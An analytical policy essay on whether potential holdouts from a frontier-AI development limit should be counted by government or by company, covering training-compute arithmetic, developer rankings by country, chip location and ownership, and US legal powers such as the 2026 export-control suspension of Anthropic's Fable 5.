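# Counting AI Holdouts by Jurisdiction Rather Than by Organization

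## What a holdout is and why the unit of counting matters

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of their day. Few organizations can build them, and proposals to make their development safer often call for a common limit, such as a cap on the size of new models, a ban on publishing models above some level of ability, or a pause in development. A holdout is a party that can build or release a frontier model and either does not agree to such a limit or agrees and then breaks it.

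The number of potential holdouts depends on whether one counts organizations or governments. Counting companies and laboratories gives perhaps a dozen or more, and the total rises whenever investors fund another. Counting the governments with legal power over those companies may give two, the United States and China, plus the few states whose firms control the making of AI chips. The difference affects whether a limit is feasible, since each additional party whose consent is necessary lowers the chance that all of them consent. A dozen rival firms would find it much harder to negotiate a limit than two governments would.

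### Why one holdout can be enough

Training a frontier model is a huge industrial undertaking, but copying one is easy. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. The largest language models have trillions of them, according to the Italian magazine Internazionale's explainer *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). Anyone with the file and enough hardware to run it has the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes trained models with data and algorithms as goods that are hard to control because they are easy to share and one person's use doesn't leave less for others.

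Suppose twelve developers could train a model good enough to help an amateur break into a hospital's network, and eleven agree not to. If the twelfth trains one and sells access over the internet, customers in every other country can use it unless their government blocks the service. This undermines the limit but can be reversed, because the model runs in data centers the developer owns or rents, and a court with power over those data centers can order the operator to switch it off. If the developer instead releases open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download, copies end up on machines whose owners it cannot identify, and nobody can recall them. A government may fine the developer or close it down, which might deter the next release, but the existing copies will still work.

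Weights can also spread through theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which a company could probably fend off cybercrime syndicates and its own disloyal staff. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) Each additional holdout therefore adds a place from which a model could be stolen, even if the holdout never meant to share it.

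Meanwhile the eleven that held back lose customers and staff to the one that did not, and their reasons for staying in the agreement weaken every month. A limit could collapse this way before the holdout's model hurts anybody.

Whether one holdout is enough to defeat a limit depends on what the limit is for. If it is meant to keep a capability out of everyone's hands, a single breach defeats it. If it is meant to buy time for safety research or reduce the number of risky projects, compliance by eleven out of twelve may deliver most of the benefit, provided that the twelfth is not the leader and the others do not try to catch up with it. The number of potential holdouts matters most for the first, more demanding kind of limit, which is the main concern in what follows.

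### The argument for counting governments

A jurisdiction is a government with legal power over a firm, a site, a person or a product. It is usually a state, but the European Union also counts when it legislates for its members.

Every AI developer operates within some jurisdiction. It has a registered seat, staff, bank accounts, and data centers that draw power from a country's grid. If a government can compel every developer on its territory to observe a limit, it no longer matters whether each one is willing. Ten laboratories in one country are ten potential holdouts under a voluntary pledge, but under a binding statute the only potential holdout is their government. The statute would cover laboratories founded later, too. An engineer who leaves a compliant firm to start a reckless one creates a new organization without adding a jurisdiction, so the count by government should also be steadier.

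That leaves the nearly two hundred states that have no frontier-capable developer, meaning no organization able to train a model near the best of its day. Any of them might host one later, but that developer would need an enormous number of AI chips, which only a few firms in a few countries can make. Supplier states are those whose firms control a step of chip production that is hard to replace. If they sell only to buyers that accept the limit, most of the world's governments do not have to agree to it, because those that refuse could not get the chips needed to exceed it. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, for example, a state without certified regulation of its frontier developers could not import advanced chips.

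This is a strong argument if four things are true:

1. The developers able to train frontier models sit in few states.
2. Those states can bind them, and will.
3. Supplier states can deny chips to everyone else.
4. The activity cannot move out of reach, either because a firm relocates or because it rents computing power abroad.

The consequences depend on which condition fails. If capable developers emerge in two more countries, the count rises by two and the argument is weaker but still holds. The argument weakens more if a government cannot or will not bind its firms, because each of those firms becomes a separate potential holdout again and the total moves back toward the count by organization. Smuggled or domestically made chips add back governments that the supplier states had excluded. If firms can relocate, a correct count may be wrong within months.

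Each condition is therefore tested separately below against evidence about actual firms, laws and shipments. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives a rough picture of where the developers are. It describes a field concentrated in a handful of countries, with the United States and China far ahead of the rest.

### How many chips a frontier model takes

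Whether refusing to sell chips can stop anyone depends on how many chips a frontier model needs. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and it is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains a FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored in a format that allows for fractions.

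Training a model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations. The model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text, and simple arithmetic then adjusts its parameters to improve the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of words. Later rounds of training refine the model's behavior and its skill at tasks such as programming. The total number of operations measures the size of the training run. According to Internazionale, OpenAI's first GPT model took 1.8 × 10^19 operations in 2018, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, took nearly 10^27. These are estimates, because the large AI companies do not publish the details.

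A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip that the American firm Nvidia released in 2022 and that performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic long standard for training. An H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity based on it, so that a newer chip with two and a half times the speed counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The number of chips for a given run then follows from one formula:

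chips needed = training FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. Chips in a large cluster spend a lot of time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% is a reasonable assumption.

For the size of the run, the best-documented large case is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI still listed it in September 2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilization performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it gets through about 3.5 × 10^21. Dividing 5 × 10^26 by that number gives about 145,000 chips. (One H100 working alone would need some 40,000 years.)

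The answer moves a lot with the assumptions, and a determined developer can choose some of them.

| Training run | Arithmetic | Days | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 16-bit | 100 | 29,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 16-bit | 100 | 145,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8-bit | 100 | 72,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 16-bit | 270 | 54,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8-bit | 270 | 27,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16-bit | 100 | 290,000 |

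Coarser, 8-bit numbers double the H100's speed and so halve the number of chips required. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks 8-bit arithmetic is probably the mainstream choice for frontier models by now, and calculates that 200,000 H100s using it for three months at 40% utilization would complete 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Longer runs also reduce the number of chips needed. Epoch AI estimates that they account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but finds that a run of more than about nine months stops making sense, because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods overtakes it. Together, 8-bit arithmetic and a nine-month run cut the requirement from 145,000 chips to 27,000. That makes denial much less reliable, although the developer has to wait nine months for the run to finish.

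Astra's training run provides a check on the formula. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip), and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each is worth about 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days. At 40% utilization, that comes to between 7.8 × 10^26 and 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes Internazionale's "nearly 10^27". This agreement is only limited support for the formula, because whoever made that estimate may have multiplied the same chips by the same days. Grok 4, with its 145,000 chips,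 remains the reference case below, although the frontier has probably moved to about twice that.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so the compute needed to be "near the best of its day" also keeps rising. Belfield noted in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP had emerged as the standard threshold for extra government scrutiny. Grok 3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The number of potential holdouts from a fixed FLOP limit therefore grows every year, but it may stay small if the limit is set at, say, a fifth of the largest current training run. This is why a count of frontier-capable developers means little unless it is given with its threshold.

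### Why so large a requirement makes states relevant

The case for compute as the point of control starts from the fact that training a frontier model takes far more than a good laptop. If a laptop were enough, the relevant unit would be the individual, and counting governments would not help. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, set out the case in February 2024 in terms of four properties of compute, and much later work uses their scheme.

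Compute is detectable because thousands of chips in one place need a large building and a large power connection. At the LessWrong commenter's ratio of 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100s, the reference run would draw about 220 megawatts, and it is hard to see how anyone could connect that load to a grid without the utility knowing. Compute is also excludable, since chips are physical objects that a seller can decline to ship and a customs officer can hold at the border. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and use the formula above to work out what they could train. Its production is also highly concentrated. Belfield compares the chip industry with the trade in nuclear equipment, where each type of item under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps of the AI supply chain have between one and three.

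Cost narrows the field further. Infobae puts the operating cost of the Astra run at $500 million to $1 billion, based on 100,000 processors running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour each. The article gives no source for the prices or the duration, so the range is rough, and it excludes salaries and all the experiments before the final run. Belfield calculated that if growth continued at its recent pace, a run in 2030 could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP and take tens of millions of H100-equivalents, with total investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Governance could then concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, which have a great deal of property within reach of the law.

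Three of these properties (excludability, concentration and cost) support the idea that supplier states can keep newcomers out. Detectability and countability help a government enforce a limit on domestic firms and help other governments check that it does. We can't tell from any of this whether a government will want to enforce one. These properties also don't apply to a finished model, which is still easy to copy, so control over chips has to take effect before or during training.

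The case also assumes that the best models will keep needing the most compute, which could turn out to be false. Belfield says the proposals would be much less useful if scaling stops yielding worthwhile gains, if better algorithms sharply reduce the compute needed, or if developers learn to spread training over many distant sites, each too small to attract notice. Sastry and colleagues raise similar worries and add that some narrow models may be dangerous while needing little compute. Counting governments does not address the risk from such models.

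Scale is also a difficulty. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite an Epoch AI figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centers and expect that stock to double roughly every nine months. A run on 145,000 H100s would use about 0.7% of that total, though the comparison is loose because the chips differ in speed. Almost no company could carry out a run of this size, but supplier states that tracked 99% of the world's chips could still miss enough of them for one.

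## Listing the developers and assigning each to a country

Counting potential holdouts by government means setting a capability threshold, listing every organization above it, assigning each one to a country, counting the countries, and then repeating the count at other thresholds. The steps are simple, but choosing the threshold and the rule for assigning countries takes judgment, and published counts tend to explain those choices only in footnotes.

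### Choosing a threshold

A threshold can measure what went into a model or how well the model performs. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute at release. That worked well while developers published the details. But the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems. For late 2026, performance rankings are therefore a better guide to which developers are at or near the frontier. Compute is still useful for setting a lower, fixed threshold.

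Two rankings cover the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. The two companies held the top five places, and Google came next with 50. The lead soon changed hands. By mid-November, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 and overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

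Arena, a website where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, converts the votes into chess-style ratings. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings on a Chinese technology site, shows Google in the first three places for November 23–29, Meta in fourth and Anthropic in the next six. OpenAI had no models in the top ten, though rankings differ widely. If a place in either Arena's general top ten or Artificial Analysis's top five qualifies a developer, the frontier consists of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of them American. A definition based on compute would probably add xAI, which SpaceX now owns, but xAI is also American.

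Chinese developers are just below this line, and a small change in the rule would include one of them. In Arena's separate ranking for front-end development (building web pages and apps), Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth with 1752 points, 12 behind GPT-6 Astra, a gap within the margin of error. If being among the best at one valuable skill is enough, the count becomes five organizations and two states.

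On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, the best open-weights entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 12 points behind the leader in October, though Moonshot had not yet released the weights. On the previous version of the index, the gap between the best open and closed models was 3 points. In the new version, 60% of the score comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, which gives developers less chance to prepare. Much of the widening probably comes from the change of tests, so a revision to one company's benchmark can move China's best open models from near parity to a clear second tier.

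### Developers within about a year of the frontier

Even if all the developers at the frontier itself are American, a limit that only the United States observed would not hold for long. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind the American ones. Arena's votes weakly support a similar gap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 at the end of May 2026, and in late November it had 1482 points in the general ranking, slightly fewer than Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. But the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had 1503 points, so voters evidently reward something besides capability.

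No ranking gives each developer's lag in months. A workable substitute is to count every organization with a model in the top 30 of Arena's general or front-end ranking in November. This adds two American developers, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Thinking Machines, to the four at the frontier. It also adds seven Chinese developers that the IT之家 digest for November 9–15 lists in the top 30: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

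ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is missing from that list, apparently by an accident of the rankings. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, tested 19 models in November. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao Seed-2.1-Pro scored 42.06 points, in the same band as models from MiniMax and StepFun, while Xiaomi's best entry scored 36.40. If the list includes Xiaomi, it should also include ByteDance, MiniMax and StepFun, which brings the number of Chinese developers to ten.

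It probably overrates some of them. On the same test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.62 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.46, so Xiaomi was much further from Moonshot than Moonshot was from Google. Someone who trusts SuperCLUE more than Arena might end the list after Moonshot and DeepSeek, but would still count two states.

The count of two countries is a minimum. IT之家 lists only the top ten entries, the Chinese entries below them and a few newcomers, so a French or Korean model in twentieth place could easily be missing.

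### Developers above 10^25 FLOP

The lowest of the three thresholds is 10^25 FLOP, which the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". By the formula given earlier, a training run of that size takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, a fiftieth of what Grok 4 needed.

Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models, and by mid-2025 had found 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold. Twelve organizations developed them: seven American, three Chinese, Mistral in France, and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The American developers made 26 of the 33.

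That list is well over a year old. It omits nine of the sixteen developers within about a year of the frontier, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose Qwen 2.5 fell just short of the threshold at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If all nine have since passed the threshold, the total is 21 organizations, still in four countries.

| Threshold | United States | China | Elsewhere | Organizations | States |
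|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | None (Alibaba on the looser rule) | None | 4 (5) | 1 (2) |
| Within about a year, November 2026 | The four above, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent, Xiaomi, Z.ai | None found | 16 | 2 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, documented by mid-2025 | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai | Aramco (Saudi Arabia), Mistral (France) | 12 | 4 |
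| Above 10^25 FLOP, late 2026, if every developer in the rows above has crossed it | The seven above, Thinking Machines | The ten within about a year, Huawei | Aramco, Mistral | 21 | 4 |

The number of organizations rises from 4 to 21 but the number of states rises only from 1 to 4, because most of the additional developers are in China. We would expect this if the argument for counting governments is right. The table also shows that selecting developers by compute gives a different list from selecting them by performance. Inflection and Aramco had crossed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 and DeepSeek was not known to have done so, yet few people would worry more about a holdout at Aramco than at DeepSeek.

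The evidence for the third and fourth states is weaker than for the first two. Saudi Arabia's place depends on one model, Aramco's Metabrain, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and marks as a low-precision estimate. If the true figure were a tenth lower, the country would drop off the list. France's place is more secure because Mistral has a second model at about twice the threshold. Some models may also have been wrongly left out, since Epoch AI named 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute.

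South Korea is the country most likely to be missing from the list. According to Stanford HAI, it produced five of the models that Epoch AI classes as notable in 2025, behind only the United States with 50 and China with 30. LG AI Research made four of the five. But a model can be notable for its citations or historical importance, so this is evidence of an active research sector, not of frontier capability. None of LG's models is among the 33 above 10^25 FLOP. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one notable model each. Using this tally to count governments would give seven rather than six, because it lists Hong Kong separately from China.

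At still lower thresholds, the number of countries is no longer small. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which a developer can cross for a few hundred thousand dollars. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* found 81 models above that threshold in 2024. The United States produced 43, China 19, the United Kingdom 6 and other countries 10, and the remaining 3 were international collaborations. About one in five therefore came from outside the United States and China, compared with one in eleven at 10^25 FLOP. Weighting models by their training compute makes the two countries' share larger. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the compute of the models in Epoch AI's notable-model database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. A limit set at 10^23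 FLOP would therefore need the consent of many governments, whereas one set near the frontier might need only two.

### Deciding which country a developer belongs to

The rule hardly matters for most developers in the table. Anthropic, for example, is headquartered in San Francisco, has no foreign parent, and runs much of its work on an Amazon campus in Indiana. Companies are harder to assign when their offices, owners and computers are in different countries.

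The registered seat is the easiest fact to look up but the least useful for assigning a developer to a country. The holding companies of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands, whose government is unlikely to supervise AI research in Beijing. Headquarters, ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership), place of training and residence of staff are more sensible criteria, but they can place the same developer in different countries.

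Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and belongs to Alphabet, which is based in California. If developers are assigned to the country of their own headquarters, DeepMind is British and two states have a frontier developer instead of one. If they are assigned to the country of their ultimate parent, DeepMind is American. Existing datasets lean toward treating it as American. Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's work under Google, and it credits the United Kingdom with one notable model in 2025 and Google with twelve, even though its country tally counts a model for any country where an author's institution is based.

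The parent's country is the better choice for a count of holdouts. If Britain forbade DeepMind to train a large model and the United States did not, Alphabet could continue the project with its staff and computers in California. If instead the United States forbade it and Britain did not, the London laboratory would have to find another source of compute, because it runs mostly on its parent's chips. So an American refusal to join a limit would create a holdout, but a British refusal alone would not. The British government can still inspect the London office or question its staff, which could be a real help to an agreement.

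ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing and AI teams in Singapore and the United States. Counting by where its staff live would assign it to three countries, and counting by where it trains models would add every country where it rents data centers. Counting by ultimate parent makes it Chinese. The US Commerce Department adopted the same test in its November 16, 2026 rule on chips rented abroad, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes. The rule treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese.

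In this case, the parent rule leaves out the host state's power. Singapore can't tell ByteDance what to do in Beijing, but it can order a data center on its own territory to disconnect a customer. It therefore makes sense to list host states, those with data centers on their territory, separately from developers' home countries. A merged list would soon be misleading. Epoch AI's cluster database of May 2025 includes a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as its user. Counting by place of training would make OpenAI a partly Emirati developer as soon as the site opened, even though the United Arab Emirates would have gained only some power over OpenAI's work there and not a developer of its own.

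Rules based on authors can also count one model several times. Our World in Data says its figures show the location of the authors' primary organization, but according to its processing notes, a model with authors at several institutions can count for several countries. This does little harm in a chart of research activity, but in a count of governments, one co-author at a Canadian university could add Canada to the list of states whose consent seems necessary. The table above therefore assigns each organization only to the country of its ultimate parent.

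### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Unlike a list of developers, a count of chips can include the capacity of organizations that publish nothing. It also shows which governments could host a large training run, whether or not they have a developer today.

Epoch AI combined customs records with data on domestic production and estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18% or so went to the rest of the world. If the world stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, that share is about 3.6 million, enough for some 25 training runs the size of Grok 4's at the same time. That is too much compute to justify leaving every other government out of the count on the basis of location alone.

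An older dataset shows a similar distribution. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 large clusters from company announcements and other public sources. They found about 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. They estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they think the distribution is broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public. The older dataset gives China the larger share even though it is more likely to undercount China, but the two datasets cover different periods and samples. Both put roughly three quarters of the compute in the United States. Epoch AI was involved in both, so the agreement is not fully independent, although customs records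 and company announcements are quite different kinds of evidence.

Ownership is more concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is a different set of chips from the 72% located in the United States, because the five companies also build data centers abroad and other American firms own chips at home. A government that can give orders to the five companies therefore has influence over some of the compute on foreign soil, which matters for the 18% just mentioned.

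The ownership estimates also have gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from the chip sellers' revenue, which the sellers may book weeks or months before anyone switches the chips on. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Some data centers have several owners. The Chinese category covers chips apparently sold to companies based in China and excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at about 3% of the world stock.

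The location and ownership of chips don't show who is training models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, so a list of owners would omit two of the four developers at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic to at least a million, and xAI to 600,000 to 700,000. In May 2025, the plan for one site in Abilene, Texas, was for Oracle to lease it, Microsoft to lease it from Oracle, and OpenAI to rent it from Microsoft. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. All these companies are American, so the leases complicate a count by organization much more than a count by government.

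The same analysis found that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together probably used less than half of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to systems that choose advertisements and posts. The rest totals at least 8 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 55 runs like Grok 4's. A newcomer with enough money could rent part of it without building anything, which is a good reason to expect the number of organizations to keep rising. But most newcomers would rent from American owners, in buildings in the United States, where the government could cut them off.

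For China the difference between location and use is larger. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to ServerNews, that Chinese organizations have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million are rented in other countries. In a count by location, that million goes to the host countries. All such totals are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of about 2.8 million in April 2026 by adding up every source of chips. A separate estimate based on what Chinese models would need was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk claimed accuracy only within an order of magnitude.

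All of these sources are incomplete. Epoch AI's list of large models includes only those that developers have disclosed, so a secret government project would not appear. H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated speed but do not account for its memory and software, which can make a large difference to actual performance.

Shares of compute are also a poor measure of what a country's developers can do. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much training compute as China, but that Chinese developers are only half a year behind. It partly attributes this to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, often another developer's. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively. If distillation does account for much of their progress, a halt in the United States would slow Chinese developers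 too, because they would have no newer American models to distill. In that case, some of the ten in the table could not push far past the current frontier on their own.

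## Whether a government can bind the developers it hosts

Sixteen developers are within about a year of the frontier, six of them American and ten Chinese. Counting them as two parties assumes that each government's commitment would bind every developer in its country. Whether a government can hold its developers to a limit depends on what the limit forbids, because different legal powers apply to training, publishing weights and selling access.

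### Grounds of legal power

| Ground | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release of weights? | Can it stop sale of access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Yes, at sites in the country | Yes, before the upload | Yes, if the servers are there |
| Seat of the company or its parent | Yes, including at subsidiaries abroad | Yes, before the upload | Yes |
| Nationality or residence of staff | Only by taking people off the project | Only by taking people off the project | Only by taking people off the project |
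| Market access | No, except by threat of exclusion | Hardly | Yes, to customers in that market |
| Export control | Only indirectly, through chips and know-how | Doubtful in the United States | Yes, to foreigners, though the US legal basis is in dispute |

A government's simplest means of binding a developer is its power over territory. It can send inspectors into a data center, seize the machines or order the utility to disconnect them, whoever owns the building. This works well against training, since a large run stays in the same place for months.

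A government has power over companies based in its country and over their subsidiaries abroad. The United States can therefore stop DeepMind's work in London by ordering its parent, Alphabet, to end it, unless Britain forbids DeepMind to comply.

Some legal duties follow people abroad. Section 744.6 of the US export regulations applies to "US persons", both individuals and organizations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum, explains that they need a license before supporting work on weapons of mass destruction, on the military intelligence of certain countries, or on specified types of chips in China. "Support" includes any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist such work. A legal briefing on Mondaq adds that the chip rules of October 2022 restricted such dealings anywhere in the world, even when no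 goods under US export control were involved. An American engineer at a Shanghai chip plant might have to get a license or resign. Training an AI model is not itself on this list. If the government added it, a foreign holdout could lose its American staff, but a Beijing laboratory staffed by Chinese citizens would be barely affected.

A government can use access to its market to influence sellers based anywhere, by setting conditions for products offered to its residents. A company may change its product everywhere to avoid losing a large market, or it may leave that market and continue operating elsewhere.

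Export control lets a government forbid companies from sending goods, software or know-how to foreigners. The United States also applies it to some goods made abroad with American technology, which matters mainly for chips. The American definition of an export is broad and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, can include showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the country or posting non-public data online. But software that anyone may obtain and pass on generally falls outside the regulations, so export control is weakest against open weights, the only form of release that nobody can undo.

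The Biden administration accepted that gap in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have required a license for some model weights but let developers publish open weights without one. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration began rescinding the whole rule that May.

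### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a frontier model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

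So a government caused the suspension, although its formal demand was narrower than a worldwide shutdown. It also obtained a set of security commitments. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed to them before Commerce dropped the controls on June 30.

The legal basis was weaker than the result suggests. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly about chips, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries but applied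 it to foreigners of every nationality.

The Harvard Law Review essay also questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything to foreigners inside the United States. For that to count as an export, the regulations require a "release" of technology, and a Fable user only sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can distill the model from enough answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the regulations exempt the machine-readable form of a program even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority plausible. A legal technology company sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the order a week later.

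The episode is good evidence that the US government can stop the sale of a frontier model within hours. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new deployments across the industry. The episode shows little about the other two acts. The letter did not order Anthropic to stop training models, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. The cutoff also worked only because Anthropic had kept Fable's weights private.

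### The United States

There appears to be no binding federal limit on frontier training. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages developers to show the government new models before release, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of their development or publication. In August the White House met with the large companies about its approach to frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

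On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its commitments: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both. None of these caps the size of a training run or restricts the publication of weights. No one can enforce the accord either. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds no penalties and no supervising agency, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Thinking Machines, one of the six American developers in the count above, did not sign.

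California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on frontier developers. The main duties in this wave of state laws are to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds safety audits. Such laws make a reckless project easier to notice, but they don't forbid a company to train a larger model. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that only a statute can override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress has so far declined to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

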